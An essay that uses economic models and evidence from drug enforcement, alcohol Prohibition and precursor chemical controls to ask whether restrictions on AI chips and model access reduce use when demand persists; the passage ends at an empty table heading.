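# Do limits on AI compute and access work when demand persists? The evidence from AI and from other supply-side campaigns

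## What a supply restriction does to a market when demand stays strong

Governments and companies restrict the supply of artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. The United States limits which advanced AI chips its companies may export to China. AI developers offer some capabilities of their strongest models only to approved customers. Regulators have blocked some chatbots and image tools in their own countries, and prosecutors charge people who ship chips in violation of the export rules. These measures limit what buyers can get but do not reduce demand, which is strong among companies, armies, researchers and private users.

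For each restriction, we need to know whether it reduces the activity it targets, by how much, and for how long. AI restrictions have a short record, much shorter than that of campaigns against alcohol, drugs, the spread of nuclear technology and online crime. Most of the examples here involve illegal drugs because economists developed most of the relevant theory by studying them.

A *supply restriction* is a rule, penalty or technical limit that makes a good or service harder to make, sell or reach, without changing how much people want it. *Persistent demand* is demand that stays strong after the restriction begins, so buyers will pay more or look elsewhere. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a one per cent price rise cuts purchases by half a per cent. Demand is inelastic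 if a one per cent price rise cuts purchases by less than one per cent, and elastic if it cuts them by more.

People get around restrictions in three ways that are easy to confuse. In *substitution*, users switch to a different product that meets the same need. In *displacement*, supply of the same product moves to other sellers, places or routes. In *diversion*, someone passes lawfully sold goods to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them, as when a distributor buys chips legally in one country and sends them to a barred customer in another. Illegal sellers usually charge a *risk premium*, an extra amount that covers the risk of seizure and punishment and the cost of avoiding them.

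*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Because a buyer may own a mixture of chips, analysts often convert the total into *H100-equivalents*, the number of the American company Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that its developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on part of the other model's ability.

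### Price, quantity, harm and duration

The price of a restricted good can be a misleading measure of whether the restriction is working, though observers often use it. A larger price rise can accompany a smaller drop in consumption. The US National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) compares two hypothetical markets in which police add the same cost to each gram sold. If users barely respond to price, the price rises sharply and consumption falls slightly, whereas if they respond strongly, the price rises only a little and consumption falls a lot.

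Trade can even shrink with almost no change in price. *The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* shows this clearly in laboratory markets, though these are very different from real smuggling. When the experimenters seized goods during trade, the estimated number of units traded fell from 14.66 to 10.01, while the price stayed near its starting level (73.31 against 75.19). Seizing the profits of buyers and sellers did not reduce trade.

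A restriction that reduces use can still increase some harms. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) distinguishes harms caused by consumption, such as overdose and dependence, from harms caused by spending, such as corruption, theft by users who need money, and violence between dealers. A restriction that cuts use but raises total spending reduces the first kind and increases the second. It can also make each remaining unit more dangerous. *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* (Caulkins, 2025) cites illegal gold miners, whose use of mercury does more environmental damage per kilogram than regulated mining. Opioid seizures may have a similar effect. *Missed opportunities*, an article on press coverage of drug seizures, cites research in which fatal overdoses more than doubled within seven days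 and 100 metres of a seizure, perhaps because users turned to unfamiliar suppliers.

Caulkins and Reuter find that drug prices mostly return to normal within a year or two of a supply disruption, as suppliers change their methods or replace what they lost. The effect lasted unusually long in Australia, which had the sharpest heroin shortage on record in 2001. The price of a pure gram rose from 750 dollars in 2000 to 2,250 dollars in 2001, and overdoses fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months. By 2002 the price had dropped to 1,500 dollars, still double the old level, and it stayed there in 2003. Researchers disagree about whether police action caused the shortage. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* reports more generally that the known supply reductions were temporary, and that it is unclear why they happened when similar efforts elsewhere achieved nothing.

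A short disruption can still have lasting effects. Some users enter treatment during a shortage and do not go back to their old habits, and some young people pass the age at which most users start. Demand also tends to become more elastic with time, since buyers adjust more to a price rise they expect to last. Suppliers adapt over time too, and nobody can say in advance whether they or buyers will adapt faster.

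### The model of an illegal market

In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) model how enforcement affects price, quantity and spending. They assume many competing sellers who can all supply any amount at the same cost per unit, so competition pushes the price down to that cost. In their model, a ban therefore changes the price by as much as it changes the cost of getting a unit to a buyer.

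Let *c* be the cost of a unit in a legal market. An illegal seller also spends an amount *A* per unit on avoiding detection. This covers concealment, slower and clumsier methods, and the expense of doing business without courts to enforce contracts. The authorities catch each unit with probability *p*. When they do, they confiscate it and impose a penalty worth *F* in money. The seller thus pays *c* + *A* for every unit shipped and expects to pay *pF* in penalties, but only a share 1 − *p* of the units arrive and earn anything. The expected cost of each unit that reaches a buyer is

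u = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Suppose the legal cost *c* is 100, the cost of avoidance *A* is 20, the probability of confiscation *p* is 0.2 and the penalty *F* is 150. The price is then (100 + 20 + 0.2 × 150) / (1 − 0.2) = 187.5. Of this, 100 is the legal cost, 20 covers avoidance, 30 replaces confiscated goods and 37.5 covers penalties. The last three make up a risk premium of 87.5.

Sellers make no profit on average at this price, but few of them break even. A seller who gets a unit through spends 120 and receives 187.5, a gain of 67.5. A seller whom the authorities catch loses the 120 and pays another 150, a loss of 270. Four of these gains offset one loss. Becker and colleagues point out that harsher punishment therefore raises the profits of the sellers who escape it, even though the average seller still makes nothing.

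In the full model, sellers also choose how much to spend on avoidance, and they spend more when penalties rise, which reduces the penalties' effect. If *F* doubled to 300 and nobody changed behaviour, the price in the example would rise to 225. That is the most it could reach, because sellers change *A* only when doing so lowers their costs.

The effect on buyers depends on the elasticity, *e*. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes the percentage change in spending is the change in price plus the change in quantity, or

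change in spending = (1 + e) × change in cost

When cost rises, spending rises half as fast if the elasticity is −0.5 and falls half as fast if it is −1.5. A price rise of 87.5 per cent is too large for this approximation, so the table uses a constant-elasticity demand curve, starting from 1,000 units sold at 100 each.

| Elasticity | Units sold at 187.5 | Change in quantity | Total spending | Change in spending |
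|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 730 | −27% | 136,900 | +37% |
| −1 | 533 | −47% | 100,000 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 389 | −61% | 73,000 | −27% |

Since competing sellers earn no profit on average, total spending equals the cost of the labour, transport, concealment, lost goods and years in prison that the trade involves. When demand is inelastic, a ban that cuts consumption raises total spending, and so draws more resources into the illegal trade. Activity at the source also falls less than consumption, because sellers ship extra to replace seized goods. If consumption falls by 27 per cent, from 1,000 units to 730, and the authorities catch one unit in five, sellers have to ship about 913, only 9 per cent below the original 1,000.

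The fall in consumption depends on the price elasticity of demand, which nobody knows well. Becker and colleagues take about −0.5 as the central estimate for illegal drugs and warn that no estimate is reliable. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with a study of drug prices and drug-related emergency visits by Michael Grossman, one of Becker's co-authors. The elasticity for cocaine came out at −0.133 or −1.73, depending on which of two reasonable assumptions he made about background trends. If those numbers described purchases, the ban in the example would cut consumption by 8 per cent or by 66 per cent.

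### Two disputed conclusions

Becker and colleagues also ask when a ban is worth having, even for a government that can catch smugglers at no cost to itself. They conclude that when demand is inelastic, a ban is worth having only if the good's marginal social value is negative. Marginal social value is what one more unit is worth to its user, minus the harm it does to everyone else. On this account, even a large harm does not justify a ban unless it exceeds the user's benefit by some margin.

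Removing one unit from a market with price *P* changes total spending by −*P*(1 + 1/*e*), where *e* is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of −0.5 this equals *P*, so suppliers use up *P* more in resources, and the user also loses the value of the unit. To break even, the restriction must prevent harm worth at least twice what the user would have paid. In the worked example, the ban removes 270 units that buyers valued at about 36,900 in total and raises the cost of supply by another 36,900. It must therefore prevent harm of about 274 for each unit that used to sell for 100, not counting the cost of policing.

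The strength of this argument depends partly on what the penalty consists of. In the model, *F* is a pure loss, which is reasonable for prison, but a fine only moves money from the seller to the state. If the whole penalty in the example were fines that the state collected, the cost of supply would rise by about 9,500, and the break-even harm would drop from 274 to about 172. Becker and colleagues agree that fines are the more efficient punishment, but they note that many illegal sellers cannot pay them. This is less of a problem for export controls, because companies that break them can often pay.

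The model's other weak point is that it values lost consumption at the price users are willing to pay. Some economists, whose work the National Research Council summarises, think cravings lead addicted people to buy drugs against their own considered preferences. If so, the price overstates what the drug is worth to them, and a ban needs smaller benefits to justify it than the model implies.

The second disputed conclusion is that a tax can cut consumption by more than a ban. Suppose the good in the same example is legal and taxed at slightly under 87.5 per unit, and the government keeps the old threat of punishment for anyone who sells without paying the tax. An untaxed seller still has a cost of 187.5. Lawful sellers can charge just below that, so they take the whole market. Buyers purchase about 730 units, as they did under the ban, but the resource cost is 73,000 instead of 136,900, and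 the treasury collects about 63,900. The government can then reduce consumption further by raising the tax and the penalty for evasion together. It seldom has to punish anyone, because almost everyone sells lawfully.

This depends on demand staying the same when the good becomes legal, and Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on this is unclear. *Violence in Illicit Markets* (Prieger and Kulick, 2014), a paper written under contract to the tobacco company Altria, adds a group of law-abiding consumers who would not buy a banned good at any price. If they are a fifth of the market, the ban in the example leaves 584 units sold, and a tax would have to raise the price to about 293 to reduce sales to the same level.

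The threat of punishment for untaxed sellers also has to be credible. Illicit cannabis sellers in places that have legalised the drug avoid both taxes and regulatory costs, and *High stakes*, an article on cannabis pricing, reports that legal flower in California cost 11 per cent more than the unlicensed kind in 2019. High legal prices push users back to illicit sellers. Lowering them wins users over, as may have happened in Oregon, where the price of a gram fell from over 10 dollars in 2016 to under 5 dollars in 2018, but low prices are a poor way to reduce drug use. The tax argument is sound in theory, but it depends on more enforcement against evaders than most legalising governments seem to provide.

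### Where chips and AI models break the assumptions

The economic model describes competing sellers of a consumer good that has no substitutes. AI chips and AI models differ on all three points, and these differences do not all change the model's predictions in the same direction.

Only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. These firms are visible, rich and easy to punish, so a restriction on them is much cheaper to enforce than one on thousands of drug dealers. Diversion begins further down the supply chain, among resellers, and analysts dispute the size of that trade. If a few large players run it, the spending result may reverse. Prieger and Kulick show that enforcement raises illegal revenue in a competitive market and lowers it when a small number of sellers each hold back output to keep the price up. Becker and colleagues find that their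 spending equation still holds under a monopoly if elasticity is constant, though a monopolist would never choose to sell where demand is inelastic.

Export controls also leave a large legal market in place. Caulkins observes that many bans do this, because they make a transaction illegal based on who is buying or selling, as when a patient resells prescription painkillers to a friend. For a chip smuggler, the legal cost *c* is then the ordinary market price abroad, and the volume of lawful trade helps hide the smuggling.

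Companies buy chips to train and run models, so their demand depends on what they expect those models to earn or achieve. A firm with a fixed budget for compute has an elasticity of exactly −1, like the crack user in the National Research Council's report who spends all her income on the drug. The 87.5 per cent price rise in the example would cut such a firm's purchases by 47 per cent. A state-backed laboratory that can ask for more money might cut back far less.

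The welfare argument changes more than the price argument when applied to chip controls. Becker and colleagues count costs to everyone, including smugglers and users, but a government withholding chips from a rival has no reason to count costs that way. It may regard the rival's extra spending as harmless or even as part of the goal, and it may put a negative value on the rival's use of the chips from the start. Becker and colleagues' case against enforcing a ban when demand is inelastic is therefore much weaker here. Their case for a tax is also much weaker, because a taxed sale still delivers the chip. The remaining costs are lost revenue for the exporting country's firms, enforcement, and whatever other suppliers build with the rival's money.

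Substitutes can make a restriction look more effective than it is. A company that cannot buy a chip may rent computing power abroad, use weaker chips, or find ways to train with less. A user who cannot reach one model may turn to an open-weight one, or to a model distilled from the restricted one. Easy substitution makes demand for the restricted product look very elastic. Purchases and spending collapse, so the restriction appears successful by the table above, although users have only switched products, much as some opioid users did after the maker of OxyContin reformulated its pill in 2010. For AI, the quantity that matters is usually the activity (training a strong model, running a cyberattack, making a fake image), and sales of one product may be a poor measure of it.

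Finally, models are files, so deleting one copy of a model's parameters takes nothing from people who hold another, whereas seizing a chip leaves somebody with one chip fewer. The cost of replacing seized goods, 30 out of 187.5 in the example, therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and so does *c*. Penalties and the cost of avoiding them can still limit the use of a leaked or stolen model, at least among firms with something to lose, but they do little about a model whose developer has published it for anyone to download.

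### Does tougher enforcement raise the price?

In all of this, enforcement works by raising sellers' costs and therefore the price. Drug researchers have spent four decades studying whether it does.

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in *Risks and Prices* (1986) that drug dealers demand payment for the risks they run, as deep-sea divers do, and pass the cost on to users. A later breakdown of the 1990 retail price of cocaine in the United States fits the theory well. The cost of the drug in Colombia made up only 1 per cent of the price. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent, compensation for the risk of injury or death 33 per cent, and seizures of drugs and assets 8 to 11 per cent. Moving a kilogram of cocaine from Bogotá to Miami added about 13,500 dollars to its price, while a courier firm would have carried a kilogram of legal goods over the same route for less than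 50 dollars.

The risk premium is largest at street level, because a retailer spreads risk over very little product. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a smuggler who wants 5 million dollars a year for the risk of moving 500 kilograms adds 10 dollars to the price of each gram, while a street seller who wants 50,000 dollars for the risk of selling half a kilogram adds 100. Chips move in valuable lots to a few buyers, with no street-level trade, so the same penalties would probably add much less, in proportion, to the price of a chip than to the price of a gram of cocaine.

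Researchers also disagree about how much a cost imposed early in the supply chain raises the final price. Suppose heroin sells for 50,000 dollars a kilogram at the border and 500,000 on the street, and interdiction raises the border price by half. If wholesalers pass on only the extra 25,000 dollars, the street price rises by about 5 per cent. If costs such as theft and risk grow with the value of the goods, every later price also rises by half, and the street price reaches 750,000. Price data from the 1980s looked more like this proportional pattern, but prices were falling at every level then, and a common cause could explain the pattern.

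Later trends in the American cocaine market are awkward evidence for *Risks and Prices*. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller in 2005 plausibly faced more than five times the risk of prison that a seller faced in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell to a quarter of its 1985 level.

Enforcement can have an effect even when prices fall, since they might have fallen further without it. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that tougher imprisonment between 1985 and 2000 had left cocaine prices 5 to 15 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Over those years the number of people in prison or jail for drug offences rose from 82,000 to 376,000. The National Research Council put the extra cost of imprisoning the cocaine offenders among them at about 6 billion dollars a year, a high cost for a price increase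 of that size.

Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed studies of how increased enforcement affects drug prices. They concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels. But they found little evidence that toughening enforcement raises prices further, even at the level of the market that police were targeting, and some weak evidence that it does not. The studies were few, measured different things, and all had serious problems. Pollack and Reuter do not claim to have shown that tougher enforcement fails. They argue that governments should have better evidence for this effect if they imprison hundreds of thousands of people partly because of it. Their conclusion carries some extra weight because one of them had helped write the theory being tested.

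The unit cost formula does not explain why the effect would fade. In the worked example, raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the price from 187.5 to 300, a larger increase than raising it from 0 to 0.2. The fading must come from the previous step, which converts police budgets into a risk per unit sold. If a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves. Caulkins and Reuter suggest other reasons. Dealers may have needed less compensation for violence as the market aged. New recruits and released prisoners replace those arrested, and dealers almost never record a loss in their accounts, so a harsher law drives them out of business only slowly.

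Several studies find that enforcement causes violence, and the usual explanation is that it raises prices and therefore revenues worth fighting over. Mejia (2014), replying to the review in *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions*, pointed out that this explanation does not work if prices do not rise. Prieger and Kulick suggest another possible explanation, that arrests upset established hierarchies and set off fights over territory whatever happens to the price. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, concluded that police should focus less on limiting supply and more on the most dangerous traffickers.

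Both the review and its critics cover old, large markets. Pollack and Reuter think enforcement may do much more against new ones, where buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other. Caulkins and Reuter add that a young market may have few experienced high-level suppliers, so one arrest removes capacity that others cannot quickly replace. They know of little direct evidence, because a market that never forms leaves no data. *Risks and Prices* treats prices as compensation for the risks sellers take, so it explains less where those risks are small. According to *A budding science of illegal markets*, experts at a workshop thought the theory explained the high fees of money launderers and people smugglers but applied less well to commercial sex, illegal fishing and wildlife.

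### Measuring the effect

A restriction's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Comparing the market before and after can misstate that effect, because demand may have changed at the same time. The National Research Council describes a case in which a supply restriction begins just as the number of teenagers grows. Drug use hardly changes, so the policy looks useless, though it has prevented a large increase. Demand for AI chips has been growing so fast that it is easy to make the same mistake about export controls.

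The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares a group that the restriction affects with a similar group that it does not, before and after it begins. In a hypothetical case, country A faces an export control and country B does not. A's purchases rise from 1,000 chips to 1,100, and B's rise from 800 to 1,200. B's purchases grew by half, and if A's would have done the same without the control, A would have bought 1,500 chips. The estimated effect is 400 fewer chips, or 27 per cent. Looking only at A's purchases would miss this effect, because they rose after the control began.

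That result assumes that A would have followed B's path. It also depends on whether "the same path" means the same percentage growth or the same number of extra chips, which would give 300 fewer. Researchers check the assumption against earlier years, and the comparison is more believable if the two groups moved together for a long time beforehand.

Displacement and diversion bias the estimate more, because they distort the comparison group's figures. Suppose 100 of the chips recorded as B's were actually bound for A. B's true purchases were then 1,100, up 37.5 per cent, which implies 1,375 for A without the control. A's true total was 1,200, so the estimated effect falls to 175 chips, or 13 per cent, less than half the first estimate. Each diverted chip had made the control look more effective in two ways, by raising B's recorded total and by being left out of A's.

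Timing causes a subtler bias. Police crack down where a drug market is growing, and governments control the technologies that rivals are buying fastest, so a simple correlation between enforcement and sales makes enforcement look useless or harmful. Researchers need restrictions that began for reasons unrelated to the state of the market, and Mejia thinks the lack of these has held back the study of drug prices as much as poor data has. AI research has the added difficulty that the most important chip controls fall mainly on China, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

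The measured size of a price increase can depend on how often prices are measured. During the American cocaine shortage of 1989 and 1990, prices rose by 50 to 100 per cent at the peak and stayed high for about 18 months. Annual averages show an increase of 24 per cent for the same episode.

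## Alcohol Prohibition in the United States, 1920 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920. It banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating" drinks, but not drinking them. Congress enforced it through the Volstead Act, which treated any drink with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol as intoxicating. This shocked brewers, who had expected to go on selling beer of moderate strength. People could keep alcohol at home for themselves, family and guests, and the law allowed wine for religious services and liquor on prescription. Factories could still make industrial alcohol, and brewers could make ordinary beer if they removed most of the alcohol before selling it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, note that a great deal of alcohol was diverted to the illegal market under these last two exemptions.

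The ban almost completely shut down the legal alcohol industry. The historian Jack Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. Distilleries fell in number by 85 per cent and legal retailers by 90 per cent. Illegal suppliers were much harder to reach, and the government did not try very hard at first. The Eighteenth Amendment gave the federal government and the states joint power to enforce the ban. The Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby behind it, expected state police and courts to do most of the enforcement, so it did not press Congress for enough money or staff. Many states then did little. Congress had already passed several wartime restrictions on alcohol between 1917 and 1919 without funding their enforcement.

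### Measuring illegal drinking

Nobody has direct figures for drinking between 1920 and 1933 because illegal sales left no tax records. Researchers rely instead on statistics from the period that tend to rise and fall with drinking, usually deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis.

Economists have most often used cirrhosis deaths to estimate drinking. Dills and Miron compared sixteen countries and found a correlation of 0.75 between average drinking and the average death rate from cirrhosis. But cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, so deaths may take a long time to rise when drinking does. They may fall much faster when drinking does, because the liver can partly recover when a drinker stops. Dills and Miron found only weak signs of this asymmetry, but they found that cirrhosis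 rates change slowly. They estimated that between 1900 and 1997, almost nine tenths of any change in one year's rate carried over into the next. A low death rate in 1925 may therefore partly reflect what people drank in 1918.

Deaths from alcoholism should respond faster, but they depend on what doctors write on death certificates, and poisonous bootleg liquor could push them up while drinking fell. Hospital admissions depend on how many beds there are and who seeks treatment. Arrests depend on the police, and comparisons with 1920 can mislead because it was the lowest year on record. In a 1920s survey reprinted by America in Class (2012), arrests for drunkenness across 518 places were 238 per cent of the 1920 figure by 1927. But in the 388 places with figures going back to 1914, police made 557,369 arrests in 1927, slightly fewer than the 559,364 in the peak year of 1916. These are totals,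 so population growth accounts for some of the rise after 1920.

All four proxies mostly track heavy drinkers, so someone who used to have a beer after work and gave it up in 1920 would not appear in any of them.

### How far drinking fell

*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses mortality, mental health and crime statistics to estimate that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent within several years. Clark Warburton, an economist who studied the ban while it was in force, estimated a smaller late effect. Thornton (1991), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites his estimate that Americans bought about 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

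Prohibition did not necessarily cause all of this. Earlier writers had compared cirrhosis deaths in years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited the ban with cutting them by almost half. Dills and Miron point out that the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had nearly reached its low point by 1919. The steepest declines came in states with no ban of their own before 1920, including New York and Pennsylvania. Arrests for drunkenness also fell early, from 106,072 in 1914 to 59,941 in 1919 in the states that already had bans.

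To separate the ban's effect from these earlier changes, Dills and Miron modelled each state's cirrhosis rate as a function of the previous year's rate, state and national bans, alcohol taxes, income, and the age and sex of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate, because the temperance movement was changing attitudes to drink in several countries. They then simulated what would have happened without national Prohibition. Across twenty versions of the model, the estimated reduction in cirrhosis deaths averaged 12.6 per cent. The estimates ranged from a reduction of 30.9 per cent to an increase of 20.8 per cent, and Dills and Miron put the overall reduction at 10 to 20 per cent.

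Dills and Miron estimate that a one per cent change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. A 12.6 per cent fall in deaths would then correspond to a fall in drinking of roughly 18 to 29 per cent, which is closer to Warburton's figure than 12.6 per cent is.

The main disagreement is over what caused the decline in cirrhosis deaths just before 1920. If the wartime limits on brewing and distilling caused much of it, the whole campaign against alcohol achieved more than the 12.6 per cent suggests. Dills and Miron doubt that they did, because the war and the influenza epidemic of 1918 killed many people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis, and immigration had collapsed. But they admit that they cannot rule it out.

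Americans in the late 1920s were probably drinking 20 to 40 per cent less than before the war, and Prohibition probably caused only part of that drop. The effect is modest for a ban that is supposed to have raised prices at least fivefold, since a fivefold rise should cut consumption by 55 per cent at a price elasticity of −0.5.

Part of the reason drinking fell less than predicted is probably that prices rose less than people thought. The usual price figures come from Warburton and another economist, Irving Fisher, and Dills and Miron note that neither allowed for general inflation of about 75 per cent. After adjusting for inflation, a fivefold rise becomes less than threefold, and the predicted fall in drinking shrinks to about 41 per cent. Some of the prices Warburton recorded were even below their pre-war level, and buyers had good reason to stock up when they found one. Bootleggers also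 paid no alcohol taxes, which offset some of the cost of hiding their business. Heavy drinkers, whom the proxies for drinking track best, may also have cared little about price.

### Did the effect outlast the ban?

Blocker makes the best-known case that Prohibition worked better than its reputation suggests. When legal sales resumed after repeal in 1933, tax records showed Americans drinking 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, less than half the pre-Prohibition level. Consumption did not pass its old peak until the early 1970s. Blocker argues that the ban had accustomed a large part of the population to drinking little or nothing.

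The low consumption figures just after repeal are weaker evidence than they seem. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, put recorded consumption in 1934 at 37 per cent of its level in 1910, the peak year. Miron and Zwiebel found that actual consumption barely changed at repeal, which would put it at 60 to 70 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level. Both estimates could be roughly right, because some bootleggers kept selling after repeal and their sales are missing from the tax records. The Great Depression also left people with less to spend. Consumption of cigarettes, which were never banned nationally, fell by about 15 per cent between 1929 and 1933.

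Blocker's evidence on drinking habits has a similar gap. In 1939, 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they never drank, and in 1960 the share was still 38 per cent. But nobody had asked the question before 1920, so we cannot tell from the polls whether Prohibition increased the share of abstainers or it was already that high.

Studies of repeal give firmer evidence because many counties stayed dry after 1933, so researchers can compare them with counties that allowed sales. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks et al., 2021) found that infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that allowed sales and by 4.7 per cent in dry counties next to them, presumably because people drove across the county line to buy alcohol. Comparing wet counties only with their dry neighbours would have missed the effect. The estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths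 between 1933 and 1939. The most likely explanation is that some women drank more during pregnancy, although the evidence for this is limited. If it is right, Prohibition was still keeping alcohol from some people in its last year, long after consumption had partly recovered.

The effects may have lasted into later life for the children who survived. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by the same three economists and Anthony Wray, found that people born in wet states in the 1930s had a 3.3 per cent higher death rate between 1990 and 2004 than people born in dry states. In both studies, the places that went wet had mostly chosen to, so they may have differed from the dry ones in ways the researchers could not measure.

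### From beer to spirits

Prohibition also changed what people drank. Beer consumption collapsed, and spirits regained ground they had been losing to beer for three quarters of a century. The standard explanation is that an illegal seller has to hide and transport the whole drink, including the water. Beer is about 4.5 per cent alcohol and spirits about 45 per cent, so a truckload of whisky contains about ten times as much alcohol as a truckload of beer.

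If 100 millilitres of alcohol costs one dollar in both beer and spirits when legal, and hiding and moving a litre of either drink costs 90 cents, then prohibition raises the price of beer more. A litre of beer contains 45 millilitres of alcohol and a litre of spirits 450, so concealment adds two dollars per 100 millilitres of alcohol in beer but only 20 cents in spirits. The same amount of alcohol now costs 3 dollars in beer and 1.20 in spirits. Actual prices moved in this direction. Thornton reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by about 270 per cent, which made beer more than twice as expensive relative to spirits. General inflation cannot explain the gap, since it affected both.

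Thornton treats this as an example of an "Iron Law of Prohibition", under which tougher enforcement makes the banned product stronger. Prohibition supports a narrower claim. Spirits gained a larger share of what people drank, but Blocker finds that the volume of spirits never returned to its pre-Prohibition level, so the ban seems to have reduced drinking of both spirits and beer, though beer by much more. Strength also wasn't the only factor. Wine consumption grew noticeably for the first time, because grape growers could still legally sell a concentrate that customers fermented at home. A drink made at home doesn't have to be transported, so its strength hardly affects how hard it is to hide. The law should therefore hold best for goods smuggled over long distances, such as drugs and chips.

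### Poisoned alcohol and homicide

Illegal alcohol was also more dangerous. Bootleggers bought industrial alcohol and redistilled it for drinking. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to remove by redistilling. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year, but Jacks and colleagues consider the methods behind them weak. They instead compared cities before and after they allowed sales again, and found that deaths from accidents other than car accidents, a category that includes poisoning, fell by 11.6 per cent, or 3,277 a year. They cannot separate poisonings from falls or drownings, but more drinking would normally cause more falls and drownings, so fewer poisonings seem the most likely explanation for the decrease.

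*Legalise it* (2021), a summary of research by Jacks and colleagues, estimates that there were 4,493 extra infant deaths a year after repeal, more than the accidental deaths that repeal prevented. By this count, repeal increased deaths overall in the 1930s, but the comparison leaves out adult deaths from long-term drinking and many other things people might care about.

The evidence on murder is less settled. The national homicide rate rose between 1911 and 1933, and the familiar explanation is that gangs fought over the liquor trade. But the period starts nine years before Prohibition, and less drinking should have meant fewer drunken killings. *Legalise it* reported that homicide fell by 14.7 per cent in cities that legalised sales, about 565 fewer deaths a year. The 2023 revision of the underlying paper does not repeat that result in its abstract or introduction, so the result deserves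 little weight. Jacks and colleagues also describe work by the economist Owens, who studied state and federal bans and found that they mainly narrowed the age range of homicide victims. That would be expected if bans added killings among people in the illegal trade, and it could happen without a large rise in total homicides.

Blocker goes further and denies that Prohibition gave rise to organised crime, on the grounds that organised crime survived repeal. This argument is weak, because gangs that grew rich on liquor could have survived by moving into other businesses in 1933.

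### Why it ended, and what carries over

Prohibition lasted fourteen years. Blocker argues that the Depression turned voters against it, because repeal promised jobs and tax revenue. Falling support for temperance does not seem to have been the cause, since voters had elected Herbert Hoover, a supporter of Prohibition, in 1928. Brewing and distilling had supplied 35 per cent of federal revenue in 1914. Governments had given up that money in good times, and the Depression made them want it back. The same pressure could act on any restriction that takes a large industry away from the country imposing it, including one on chip exports.

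Other features of Prohibition apply less well to AI. Anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket can make alcohol, so closing every brewery still left millions of potential producers, whereas nobody can make an advanced AI chip at home. There were also tens of millions of drinkers, most of whom broke no law by drinking, and the police could not have watched them all. Large buyers of AI chips, by contrast, run data centres that are hard to hide. Open-weight models are closer to alcohol in both respects.

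## Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine and fentanyl

Makers of synthetic drugs are more constrained than home brewers were under Prohibition, because they need particular chemicals, called *precursors*, that react to form the drug. The main precursors for methamphetamine used to be ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Only large industrial plants can make them. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, just nine factories in the world made them.

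Controlling a precursor therefore has the same advantage as controlling AI chips. The government can supervise a few lawful companies, whose sales records help to trace the goods, instead of chasing thousands of hidden drug makers. But a complete ban would burden the millions of people who want cold medicine.

Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, explain that controls should raise the cost of making a drug until suppliers find new sources or new methods. But raw materials are usually a small part of what users pay. If they account for 1 dollar in every 100 and their price rises tenfold, the drug costs 9 per cent more, and consumption falls by about 4 per cent at an elasticity of −0.5. A control has a much larger effect if makers can't get enough of the chemical at any price. At the same elasticity, if output halves, the drug's price has to quadruple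 before users want only half as much. Whoever still has the chemical collects the extra money, which gives everyone else a strong reason to find a new source.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In 1988 Congress regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, so methamphetamine makers turned to tablets. A 1993 law closed part of this gap and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors that American methamphetamine makers used. Between May and December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the DEA seized over 25 metric tons of precursors from three companies. One manufacturer's records showed purchases of about 191 metric tons. The DEA was also working with foreign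 governments to stop shipments before they reached the United States, so the closures were only part of the disruption.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the aftermath, mostly in California. They combined data on methamphetamine's price and purity with hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, and arrest statistics. They had no comparison group, so their argument relies on timing. The disruption was sudden and very large, its cause was known, and the measures it should have affected changed together.

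| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Time until close to the old level |
|---|---|---|
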